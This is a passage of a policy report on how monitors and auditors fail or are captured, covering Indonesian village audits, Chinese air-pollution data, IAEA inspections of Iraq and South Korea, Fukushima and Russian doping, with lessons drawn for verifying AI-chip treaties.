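Missing money averaged 24% of reported spending across all the villages. In villages certain to be audited, the share was just under 20%, about eight percentage points lower than it would have been without that certainty. So if auditors colluded in the theft, they did not do so often enough to cancel the effect of the audits. But a striking amount still went missing when officials knew an audit was coming.

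One likely reason is that the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found evidence that could prove a crime. Prosecutions were rare, and officials had more reason to fear embarrassment, since the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Project officials in audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, so some of them may have switched to favouritism, which the audits did little to prevent. A chip agency could likewise inspect every registered data centre and find mainly procedural faults, such as missing signatures.

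Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Sending out hundreds of invitations per village raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but did not measurably reduce the total amount missing. Anonymous comment forms helped only where schools handed them out. When the village government helped distribute the forms, local elites could steer them to their supporters. This is a small example of common control, because the officials under scrutiny influenced who could complain about them.

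The study measures theft by the people being monitored and provides less evidence about the auditors' honesty. It also covers small projects in two provinces, where the central government had little to gain from the missing gravel.

### Cities that reported on their own air

For years, Chinese cities measured their own air pollution while the central government judged them on the results. Their position was closer to that of a national agency that reports on its own country's chips.

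Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, describe one incentive to misreport. China counted a day as a "blue sky day" if its air pollution index was 100 or less. From 2003, a city needed at least 80% blue sky days in a year to qualify for a national environmental award, rising to 85% in 2007. Under the 80% requirement, a city needed 292 blue sky days in a 365-day year, so a city with 288 could qualify by lowering four readings that were just above 100.

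Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of misreporting in cities' daily reports of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) from 2001 to 2010. If the reports were accurate, the number of days should change smoothly as readings pass the cut-off, but about half of the cities had a suspicious break there. Suspicious reports also tended to occur on days when they were hardest to detect, which suggests intent more than carelessness.

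This method is weak because it has no second reading to check the first against. A break at the cut-off suggests that somebody changed some of the figures, but it does not show who changed them or by how much. A city could also escape the test by lowering all its readings by the same percentage, which would leave no break. A real order to cut emissions on borderline days might produce a few extra blue sky days without any misreporting. The test would be even weaker for AI training runs, since a developer can lawfully plan a run that ends just below a reporting threshold.

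China's later switch to automatic monitors gave researchers a more independent check on reported pollution. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 before-and-after comparisons around the dates when cities automated. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct and the air had not changed, the earlier reports had understated PM10 by about 26% (0.35 ÷ 1.35).

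Weather or economic growth can't easily explain such a sudden jump. But the new instruments might read higher than the old ones for technical reasons, so dishonesty may not account for all of the 35%. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that residents had been taking too few precautions.

US embassies and consulates in some Chinese cities ran their own air monitors, whose results local officials could not edit. Respiratory Therapy's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes an analysis of five large cities that found statistically significant differences between the US data and data from local stations. Accurate monitors in different parts of a city can give different readings, so a gap at one site is weak evidence of misreporting, though a consistent gap in one direction would be stronger evidence.

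### Cotton, water sprays and side contracts

Automation made it harder to change a figure by hand, but at first city environmental bureaus still ran the machines. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how some local officials distorted the readings. A common method was to spray water near a station's sensors, which lowered the reading. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes removing it when the readings looked too low and putting it back when pollution rose. The authorities arrested five of the city's environmental officials, according to Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017).

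The central government also sent its own inspectors to factories. In February and March 2017, the environment ministry checked 8,500 businesses in 18 northern cities and found that more than 3,100 had altered data from their legally required monitors. In Hebei province, one glassmaker had hired an unlicensed equipment manufacturer to change its nitrogen oxide readings, and police detained several executives of a heating company over similar tampering. A porcelain maker in Henan had altered its equipment so badly that its readings for sulphur dioxide emissions were negative.

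These inspectors answered to a ministry in Beijing, not to a mayor whose tax revenue depended on the factories. They found tampering that local regulators had overlooked, tolerated or protected, and the ministry's figures don't show which. Caixin reports that local officials who put economic growth ahead of clean air are an obstacle to enforcement, but the offenders it describes in Hebei are companies. The share of businesses caught, about 36%, may overstate the rate for all factories if the ministry visited suspicious ones first.

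The ministry had meanwhile decided to take control of the air monitoring stations from the cities. In late 2015 it divided nearly all of the roughly 1,500 stations into 12 lots and awarded two lots to each of six private firms. It split most provinces between two firms, which made it easier to compare neighbouring cities. The ministry also paid the operating costs, so an outside authority now chose and paid the monitor, as in Gujarat.

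But a city could still hire its monitor for other work, such as running extra stations in industrial zones. Fisman and colleagues examined 431 contracts between local environmental bureaus and the six firms, comparing each city's dealings with its own monitor with its dealings with the other five. After the reform, the chance that a city signed a new contract with its own monitor in any given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the others. Among pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018, the average chance in 2015 had been 12.5%.

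After a city signed a contract for more work with a firm that already had staff and equipment there, the city's stations reported 3% to 5% less pollution, while satellite estimates for the same areas showed no significant change. Convenience is an innocent explanation for choosing the firm, but it is less clear why it would affect the readings.

By convention, city leaders over 57 are unlikely to be promoted. Fisman and colleagues found the rise in contracts only in cities whose Communist Party secretary, the most powerful local official, would be 57 or younger at the national congress of March 2018. Convenience should matter equally to younger and older secretaries, but a good pollution record is more useful to those who can still be promoted.

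Once a city had signed a contract with its monitor, factories within 15 kilometres of a station became less likely to receive an air pollution penalty relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away. Most of this gap appears to come from more penalties for the distant factories, with only a slight fall near the stations. The distant factories tended to be smaller and cleaner, so the bureaus kept enforcing the law but seem to have moved their effort away from the larger polluters.

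This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment because cities chose whether and when to sign the contracts. Satellite estimates also track ground readings only loosely and could miss a small real improvement. However, reported pollution showed no downward trend before the contracts, and the satellite results were similar with another dataset. Fisman and colleagues estimate that, in the dirtier cities with such contracts, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the gains from better monitoring. That range comes from dividing one rough estimate by another from a different study, so it deserves much less weight than the gap between ground and satellite readings.

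Gujarat's reform worked for two years, while China's apparently left a loophole that cities soon used. One difference is that the Gujarat plants were small or medium-sized and had less to offer a monitor than a city government, which buys many services and can wait for its favours to be returned. The contracts are a form of the transfers in Tirole's supervisor model, except that they were lawful and the government published them. A firm hired to count a country's chips would face the same temptation to misreport if it also hoped to sell other services to that country's government.

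### Clean air on the right days

Local authorities and polluters can also distort monitoring without changing any readings. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air quality monitors take a sample only once every six days, on a fixed schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that the air in monitored areas was significantly worse on the days between samples than on sampling days. Weekly patterns, such as lighter traffic on Sundays, can't easily explain this, because a six-day cycle falls on each day of the week in turn.

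The gap was especially large when pollution was high and a city was at greater risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on sampling days, which Zou interprets as a sign that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to a research summary by the American Economic Association, the areas with the largest gaps were closely associated with wood product manufacturing and mining.

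Satellites observe haze from above, so they don't directly measure the ground-level concentrations that the law limits. The extra warnings are only indirect evidence of what city officials intended. But the central finding holds even if nobody falsified data. The monitors may have worked perfectly and still given a misleading picture of the year, because polluters could predict when they would run. Similarly, an operator with a week's notice of an inspection could borrow 600 chips to replace the ones it had sold, and an honest inspector would count them.

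An agency can also miss pollution by switching its monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou test for this using local governments' own forecasts. When a US county expects bad air, it issues a public alert. If its monitors are more likely to stop working on alert days, the county may be avoiding readings it expects to be bad.

They first applied the test to a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, whose operators were suspected of shutting it down during "Bridgegate", a 2013 traffic jam. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters of monitors that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas.

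At the usual 5% significance level, about 65 of 1,300 honest monitors would look suspicious by chance, so Mu and colleagues used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests. Those methods don't rule out causes other than chance. For example, heat or heavy pollution might make equipment break down more often on the days when counties issue alerts. The results are a good reason to inspect the monitors in those 14 areas, but they don't prove that anyone ordered a shutdown.

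The idea could be useful for compute monitoring because it needs only the agency's own records. If a chip agency rates some data centres as high-risk and then cancels a disproportionate share of its visits to them, investigators could detect the pattern in those records. They would still have to check for ordinary reasons, such as visits to high-risk sites being harder to arrange.

### When the top of the government wants concealment

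In all of these cases, some higher authority wanted more accurate information than it was getting. Gujarat's pollution board helped design the experiment that exposed its own audit system. Indonesia's central government sent auditors to the villages, and China's automated the monitors and then took them away from city governments. In the United States, cities and counties had to meet a federal standard. None of the studies tests what happens when the highest authority in the country wants the violation hidden.

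This matters because some of the remedies depend on who runs them. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat is a clear example. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

score = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of the backchecks

They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose figures matched the backchecks exactly would score zero. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

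Suppose that a plant's true particle reading is 250, the limit is 150 and the standard deviation is 100. If the backcheck also reports 250, an honest auditor scores 0 and one who reports 140 scores −1.1. But if the government tells the colleges doing the backchecks to report 140, the dishonest auditor scores 0 and the honest one scores +1.1, which could cost her up to 17,500 rupees per audit. The formula rewards agreement with the backcheck even when the backcheck is false, so a government that controlled both the formula and the backchecks could use the same bonus to make its inspectors lie consistently.

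Random assignment would not help either if every auditor on the list had the same instructions. Audits that are certain to happen, like those Olken studied, would not help if the central auditors wanted the money to stay missing. These measures address dishonesty among the subordinates of whoever runs them, so they are much more useful to a government that wants a true count of its chips than to one that hides chips from its treaty partners.

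Even a government that wants accurate data may accept less accuracy to meet other goals. China did not bar the six firms from selling other services to the cities they monitored, and Fisman and colleagues know of no public discussion of why. They speculate that a ban would have discouraged firms from bidding. The central government may have accepted some risk of collusion to get the stations running, or it may not have foreseen the problem.

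Researchers also depend on governments for much of their evidence. The Chinese contracts were available because the finance ministry's procurement database once gave public access to nearly all government contracts since 2015. Since 2024, it has given public access only to contracts from the last three years. Fisman and colleagues had already collected their data, but anyone starting the same study now would not find the contracts from the reform period on the public site.

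Evidence that foreign agencies collect is harder to suppress. The satellite estimates came from NASA, the US space agency, and the US State Department ran the embassy monitors, so neither depended on Chinese officials reporting honestly. The embassy monitors are probably the closest thing in this literature to a treaty partner making its own measurements, but they worked because air moves freely across an embassy wall. For chips, only very large sites give outsiders anything similar to measure.

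Studying concealment at the top of government requires an independent measurement to compare with official reports, and a government that successfully hides a violation leaves researchers without one. The lack of such studies therefore does not mean that this concealment is rare.

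## Official inquiries into failed national monitors

Most of the evidence on governments that want a violation hidden comes from inquiries that began after a monitor had failed. Four of them dealt with Iraq's secret bomb programme, undeclared nuclear experiments in South Korea, the Fukushima accident in Japan and doping in Russian sport. Doping tests have little in common with AI chips, but the Russian case is unusually well documented. All four failures were eventually discovered, so we can't use them to estimate how often states weaken their monitors without anyone noticing.

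### Iraq before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Under these checks, called IAEA safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find.

Iraq signed its agreement in 1972. According to a written answer in the UK Parliament, the facilities it had declared included two research reactors at Tuwaitha, in Baghdad. Tuwaitha belonged to the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, the national body that dealt with the inspectors. Meanwhile, the government was secretly trying to enrich uranium and design a bomb. According to the research group NTI, this work involved a vast number of organisations, machine shops and production facilities, many of them away from Tuwaitha.

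Iraq's government controlled its atomic energy commission, the secret nuclear programme and the list of declared sites. The IAEA inspected only sites on that list, so an honest inspector could find everything at Tuwaitha in order and miss the programme. A chip register has the same weakness, since even inspecting a random sample of its entries can't reveal an unregistered data centre.

The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. UN Security Council Resolution 687 then required Iraq to detail its weapons stockpiles and gave inspectors far greater powers. David Kay, who led some of the IAEA teams, recalls in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* that Iraq first declared, on 19 April 1991, that it had no prohibited nuclear material. Its second declaration, eight days later, listed the material the IAEA already knew about but left out much larger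 amounts that Iraq had secretly bought or made, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It also omitted two uranium-processing plants at Al Jesira.

In June, Iraqi authorities denied Kay's team access to sites, and Iraqi personnel once fired warning shots. Turning inspectors away suggests deliberate concealment rather than a paperwork oversight. Inspectors later found huge magnet poles (pictured in the IAEA Bulletin, 1992) for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnetic fields. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the UN Secretary-General on 7 July, after two months of inspections, offering an account of what he still called a "peaceful nuclear programme".

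Even accurate accounts of the declared material offered limited protection. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to turn highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards into a weapon, according to a history on exportcontrols.info. Inspectors could confirm that the uranium was present when they visited, but not what Iraq would do with it afterwards, and a count of chips has the same limit.

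The resolution imposed its duties on the Iraqi state, so the inspectors had little need to establish which officials had lied. Their discoveries left no serious doubt that the state had deceived them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* says it is still open to debate how close Iraq came to completing a bomb.

Inspectors got that much access only because of a military defeat, so the case is weak evidence of how well they would do against a government that can refuse them. The IAEA later developed the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it wider access in ordinary times. South Korea's adoption of the protocol led to the next case.

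### South Korea, 2004

South Korea's Ministry of Science and Technology was responsible for reporting nuclear material to the IAEA. Much of the country's nuclear research took place at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI). On 23 August 2004, six months after the Additional Protocol took effect in South Korea, the government told the IAEA that KAERI scientists had enriched uranium in 2000. It said it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004.

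Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, above the roughly 0.7% found in natural uranium. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had enriched uranium with lasers. Inspectors went to South Korea within days and learned of other undeclared work, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes.

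| Undeclared activity | Date | Amount | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide used; product barely enriched (0.72%) | It found open-source information and asked |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in 2.5 kg of irradiated uranium | It found particles in samples from a laboratory |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | South Korea disclosed it during the 2004 inspections |
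| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg of enriched uranium, averaging 10.2%, with a peak of 77% | South Korea declared it |

The peak figure led to headlines such as Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb grade uranium*. But at the average enrichment, 200 mg contains only about 20 mg of uranium-235. The IAEA confirmed that the laser experiments were laboratory-scale and involved small quantities.

It was harder to establish what the government had known. In *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (2004), Kang, Suzuki and Hayes accept that KAERI hid the enrichment from the ministry. They argue that the institute confessed because the Additional Protocol would let inspectors take environmental samples, such as wipes from laboratory surfaces, which would probably reveal traces of the uranium. South Korea told the IAEA that only KAERI's president had authorised the laser experiments, which involved about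 14 scientists.

The government's conduct gave outsiders reason to doubt this account. It had refused IAEA requests to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. It allowed a visit in March 2004 but no environmental sampling, and continued to assure the IAEA that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* cites a source in Vienna who said there were serious questions about the government's claim of ignorance, since the experiments had taken place in government facilities.

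The refusals could have been innocent. A South Korean embassy official told Arms Control Today that Seoul had not been obliged to allow the inspections, and the IAEA described its first two requests as a "transparency measure". The ministry may have believed KAERI's assurances and refused on principle, or because the institute advised it to. Kang and colleagues concluded that the enrichment was not state policy, but they wrote in early September, two months before the IAEA published its detailed account of the refusals.

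The plutonium experiment makes it harder to believe that the authorities were merely uninformed. IAEA laboratories found two suspicious particles in November 1997. The technique was fairly new, so the agency treated the result cautiously and did not raise it with South Korea until December 1999. South Korea acknowledged separating plutonium only in March 2004, after more samples had confirmed the first result.

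South Korea had also filed false records. Its inventory of 31 May 1982 listed the fuel assembly as still in a reactor core, although scientists had already removed and dissolved it to separate the plutonium. The next year, South Korea reported the assembly as a discarded item that had never been irradiated. The state's official accounts were wrong for more than 20 years, and the error hid work that the IAEA would have wanted to examine. The records do not prove that ministers knew, because someone at KAERI could have used them to deceive the ministry.

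The case is hard to classify as either capture or individual lapse. If the government's account is true, the institute's president approved the laser work, so it was not simply a few scientists evading their institute. The undeclared activities that the IAEA listed as violations ran from 1982 to 2000, a long time for a problem to depend on particular staff. The institute may therefore have concealed nuclear work systematically, while the ministry above it failed because it did not know about the work.

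The IAEA did not need to resolve this to find that South Korea had broken its agreement by failing to report nuclear material, products and waste, and design information for several facilities. The agency called these failures a "matter of serious concern" but saw no sign that the experiments had continued. It could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because the laboratories no longer existed. Officials also said that no operating records of the plutonium experiment remained.

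On 26 November 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of representatives of member states, agreed on a short conclusion by its chair (IAEA, 2004). The board shared the director general's concern, noted that the quantities involved were small, and welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and cooperation. It did not refer the case to the UN Security Council and only asked the director general to report "as appropriate".

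Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) contrasted this outcome with the treatment of Iran, which the agency reported on the same week. It argued that South Korea had admitted similar violations and had enriched uranium to a much higher level, 77%, yet only Iran faced an indefinite investigation. The comparison gives too much weight to the enrichment level, since a few milligrams made in a laboratory reveal little about a country's intentions. But the board praised South Korea's cooperation without addressing its earlier refusals, which suggests that a state could conceal work for years and lose little if it cooperated once discovery was near.

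Politics also influenced the debate over referring South Korea to the Security Council. Diplomats told The Irish Times that Washington, South Korea's main ally, wanted the Council to take up the issue as a precedent for Iran (*South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium*). A council of states deciding what to do about undeclared chips would face the same pressure to use one country's case as a precedent for another's, even if its inspectors agreed on the facts.

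### Japan, 2011–2012

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a major accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, which belonged to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant's safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission that December under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. It was the first independent commission the Diet had chartered, and it reported about six months later. In his opening message to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, Kurokawa wrote that the disaster "could and should have been foreseen and prevented".

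The commission rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. It found that regulators and TEPCO's management had had several opportunities to take precautions but had "deliberately postponed decisions", failed to act or made choices that were convenient for themselves (quoted in Common Dreams, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012). The commission concluded that the root causes lay in organisational and regulatory systems that supported faulty reasons for decisions, not in "the competency of any specific individual".

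Kurokawa traced the problem to the oil shocks of the 1970s, when government and business both embraced nuclear power as a route to energy security. He wrote that officials in the responsible bureaucracy learned to put defending their organisation ahead of public safety. Companies came to routinely resist regulation and cover up small accidents. In this account, the regulator was lenient without being ordered to be, because its staff worked for a ministry that wanted the industry to grow.

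This differs from the usual picture, in which an industry captures its regulator. The government had wanted nuclear power for its own reasons, so a lenient decision could have served the ministry, TEPCO or both. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, an accuser would have to show that the industry's actions had shifted policy. In his message, Kurokawa describes a shared outlook, which is weaker evidence of capture than a record of TEPCO persuading officials to drop a particular safety measure. Investigators would face the same difficulty if a trade ministry both promoted and inspected data centres.

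The commission's finding about individuals leaves open whether particular officials broke a duty or deserved punishment. Competent people can still postpone a decision because it is inconvenient, and the commission accused both regulators and managers of doing this deliberately. Kurokawa himself referred to "willful negligence" and noted that his commission had harshly criticised numerous individuals and organisations, but he said that its goal was to learn from the disaster and not to lay blame.

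Kurokawa's cultural explanation is more doubtful. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. He suggested that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have produced the same result. One accident isn't enough to separate the effect of national culture from that of the regulator's organisation. Investigators would need to compare Fukushima's regulator with Japanese safety bodies that had no promotional role, or with foreign regulators that had one. Blaming a whole culture also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, since the officials who postponed decisions share that culture with those who objected.

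Other inquiries divided the blame differently. The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) by the government-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations discussed the regulatory bodies and TEPCO's competence separately. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a scholarly comparison of four investigations, found that each emphasised different issues and explained the accident differently. It argued that reading them together gives a fuller picture and reveals open questions. The commission's "root cause" is therefore better read as one well-supported explanation among several.

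None of the inquiries could test whether a more independent regulator would have forced TEPCO to prepare. Japan later moved nuclear regulation out of the economy ministry, but *Lessons From Fukushima* expressed doubt that those responsible had really begun to put the public's interests ahead of the utilities'.

### Russia's anti-doping laboratory, 2011–2020

In anti-doping tests, an official divides an athlete's urine between an A bottle and a B bottle so that the result can be checked on a second sample. A laboratory accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) screens the A sample and, if it finds a banned substance, runs a second test on it to confirm the result. The athlete can then ask for a test of the B sample. Laboratories enter their results in an international database.

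The Moscow laboratory was one of these accredited bodies. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, was a respected scientist who published new methods for detecting steroids. He was also secretly developing a steroid mixture that would leave the body quickly so Russian athletes could avoid detection.

Suspicion grew after a German television documentary in December 2014. WADA then visited the laboratory unannounced and seized more than 3,500 samples. In May 2016, Rodchenkov, by then in the United States, described the scheme to the *New York Times*. WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a law professor, to investigate. He published a first report within two months and a fuller one that December.

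*The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes a system at the laboratory that McLaren called the "disappearing positive methodology". When an initial screen showed a banned substance, the laboratory stopped the analysis and asked the Ministry of Sport what to do. In some of the spreadsheets that McLaren's team recovered, an official had marked each athlete "save" or "quarantine". If the answer was "save", the laboratory entered a negative result in the database. McLaren found records of more than 500 positive screens that the laboratory had reported as negative.

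The scheme changed as WADA's checks improved. In September 2012, WADA asked for both bottles of 67 samples that the Moscow laboratory had reported as negative. Rodchenkov knew that ten of them contained banned substances. His staff replaced or tampered with the urine in the A bottles of those ten samples, but they could not open the B bottles, whose caps were supposed to be tamper-proof. By February 2013, the FSB, Russia's security service, had learned to remove the caps. The laboratory first swapped samples at a competition that July, in what amounted to a rehearsal for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi.

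At Sochi, staff passed urine sample bottles at night through a hole in the laboratory wall to a room next door. An FSB officer took the B bottles away and returned them open. The team then replaced the contents with clean urine that the same athlete had supplied months earlier, sometimes adding salt to match the density on the original form. From January 2014, WADA also required laboratories to upload each athlete's steroid profile, which would show unusual changes over time. The Moscow laboratory responded by falsifying profiles too.

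The B sample resembles the backchecks on pollution auditors in Gujarat, but the Russian state controlled the building where both samples were kept, so it could corrupt the second reading as well as the first. WADA's rules made this harder and probably forced more people to take part, which left more evidence for McLaren to find. The rules did not prevent it while the samples stayed under Russian control.

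McLaren relied heavily on Rodchenkov, who had helped run the scheme. McLaren argued that Rodchenkov had a strong incentive to tell the truth because the United States might deport him for lying. That argument is weak, since the same fear could make him stick to a false story. The physical evidence is much stronger. An expert showed that someone could remove and replace the sample bottles' caps without leaving marks visible to an untrained eye. On closer examination, all 33 B bottles tested from athletes on a list of protected competitors had scratches inside the caps. Eight Sochi samples had salt levels impossible in a healthy person's urine, and samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

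McLaren concluded that the Ministry of Sport had directed the manipulation with the FSB's active help, and that the evidence for a systematic cover-up met the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". He identified more than 1,000 athletes who appeared to have taken part in the scheme or benefited from it. But he did not judge whether the evidence was enough to convict any of them of a doping offence. He had no authority to bring cases, and sports federations and Russian officials held some of the evidence. He also did not have access to the laboratory's computer records.

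#### Why the court cleared many athletes

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) used some of this evidence to sanction Russian athletes who had competed at Sochi. Thirty-nine of them appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018), the highest court for most sporting disputes. It upheld 28 appeals in full because it found too little evidence that those athletes had broken the rules. In the other 11 cases, it confirmed the violations but reduced life bans from the Olympics to exclusion from the next Winter Games.

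The court published two of its decisions together, and their outcomes differed because of the evidence. Aleksandr Zubkov's samples contained an impossible amount of salt, yet DNA tests confirmed that the urine was his. He had no plausible explanation, and the judges inferred that he had given clean urine before the Games so that somebody could swap it in later. The judges had no direct evidence that Alexander Legkov had used a prohibited method, and they found the circumstantial evidence too weak to make up for this.

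The judges required proof that an athlete was "personally and knowingly implicated" in the swapping. An athlete's name on a list of protected athletes could show that officials meant to protect the athlete, but not that the athlete had agreed. McLaren had acknowledged that some athletes might have taken part unknowingly.

The IOC (2018) complained that the Court of Arbitration for Sport had ignored the proven existence of the scheme in the 28 cases and had required stronger evidence than in earlier decisions. WADA (2018) also expressed serious concern and insisted that all 39 athletes had been part of Russia's doping programme. Their objection has some force, since an athlete on a protected list is more likely to have cheated than one chosen at random. But the court had explained when it announced the results that its task was to assess 39 individuals, not to decide whether an organised scheme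 had existed.

#### The altered laboratory data

WADA still wanted the Moscow laboratory's records, which could help convict athletes who had cheated and clear the others. It made access to the records a condition for the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) to remain in good standing. In January 2019, WADA experts copied more than 23 terabytes of data in Moscow, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Svetlana Sleptsova v. International Biathlon Union (IBU)* (2024).

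WADA already had another copy of the laboratory's database, which included positive screens that the laboratory had never reported. Its investigators found that somebody had deleted and altered parts of the Moscow data before handing it over. They also found planted messages meant to suggest that Rodchenkov had run a private scheme to extort money from athletes (WADA, 2021).

Whoever forged these messages was trying to make systematic capture look like the corruption of one director. That explanation is convenient for a state that has been caught, because the director can take the blame while the people who instructed him keep their jobs. The forgery failed largely because WADA had a copy that the Russian authorities did not control. An investigator with only the official records might have found private corruption plausible.

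In December 2020 the court ruled that RUSADA had broken the anti-doping code by failing to ensure that WADA received the authentic data. It imposed two years of penalties, which were lighter than those WADA had requested. According to Doping.nl's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020), the judges added that this leniency was not a "validation" of how RUSADA or the Russian authorities had behaved. RUSADA (2021) disputed the findings of manipulation and called the court's assessment flawed and one-sided, but decided not to challenge the ruling.

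WADA had never accused RUSADA itself of changing the data (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2021). The ruling therefore held a national agency responsible for failing to deliver unaltered records, even though someone else may have falsified them.

### What each kind of fault requires as proof

The inquiries reached firmer conclusions about institutions than about the people in them, partly because investigators can show that a state or an agency broke an obligation without proving what a particular person knew.

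| Inquiry | Question | Proof of personal knowledge required? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA on South Korea | Did the state fail to report nuclear material? | No | Yes; the government's knowledge remained unproven |
| Japan's parliamentary commission | Why was the plant unprepared? | No | Mainly organisational and regulatory causes |
| McLaren on Russian doping | Did officials organise a cover-up? | Not for each athlete | Yes, "beyond a reasonable doubt" |
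| Sports court on 39 athletes | Did each athlete break the rules? | Yes | Proven for 11 |
| Sports court on RUSADA | Did the agency fail to secure authentic data? | No | Yes |

McLaren and the sports court were answering different questions, and evidence that is overwhelming on one question can be weak on the other. McLaren could therefore meet the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while the IOC failed to meet a lower standard against 28 athletes. The court applied "comfortable satisfaction", which the anti-doping code places between the ordinary civil standard and the criminal one.

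Suppose one in five honestly handled bottles would have scratches like those McLaren's experts found. If the scratches occurred independently, the chance of finding them on all 33 bottles would be 0.2^33, or about 1 in 10^23, so somebody had almost certainly tampered with many of them. Scratches on one athlete's bottle would be much weaker evidence, because an honestly handled bottle would have a 20% chance of showing them. The group calculation also assumes independence, but a design fault in the bottles or an unreliable method could make all 33 look suspicious without any tampering. McLaren's salt and DNA tests therefore matter because neither relies on the caps.

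Proof of tampering does not show what the athlete knew. If 85% of the 39 athletes who appealed had knowingly cheated, banning all of them would punish about 33 guilty athletes and 6 innocent ones. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) defended the court's approach by arguing that a lower standard of proof would risk punishing innocent athletes for a conspiracy around them.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport also required stronger evidence for more serious accusations. In the Zubkov and Legkov decisions, the judges said that the standard stayed the same but that a grave charge needed more convincing evidence. In *Olga Zaytseva v. IOC* (2020), the judges described the standard as "a kind of sliding scale", under which a graver charge requires greater certainty. The two formulas would probably lead to the same result in most cases. Under either, it would be much harder to prove that a trade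 minister ordered a cover-up than to prove that a country's chip register was wrong.

A high standard of proof against individuals is a problem when the state controls the evidence. South Korea had no operating records of the plutonium experiment to offer the IAEA, and Russian investigators sealed the Moscow laboratory's sample store before McLaren could examine it. Records might be missing because of age, bad filing or deliberate destruction. But if every doubt benefits the accused, a government can protect its officials by destroying the evidence or refusing to share it.

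The RUSADA ruling dealt with part of this problem by treating the failure to provide authentic records as a violation in itself. WADA had to prove only that the data were false, not who had changed them. This can be unfair to the agency that has to produce the records. RUSADA may have had little power over the laboratory's data, since Russia's main federal investigating authority, which answers to the president, sealed the sample store in 2016. A compute treaty could avoid this by placing the duty to provide authentic records on the state, which controls both the agency and the investigators who can shut it out.

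## The United States chip export agency, 2025–2026

No compute treaty is in force, so the main record of an agency monitoring AI chips comes from US export controls. The Commerce Department runs these controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In late 2026, former officials, members of Congress and the Treasury secretary accused the department of failing to act against companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Commerce rejects the accusation.

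BIS monitors firms that buy and sell US chips, whereas a national agency under a compute treaty would check whether its own country keeps its promises to other countries. The dispute also differs from the Iraqi and Russian cases because several parts of the US government wanted BIS to be stricter, and one of them said so on television. Much of the evidence is only weeks old, and a lot of it comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

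### What BIS does

BIS writes export rules, grants or refuses licences and investigates suspected violations. It can bring an administrative case against a company or refer the matter for prosecution, as CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* explains. Its agents also carry out end-use checks abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who has led the bureau since early 2025, reports to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. An instruction from either man could affect rules, licences and investigations at the same time.

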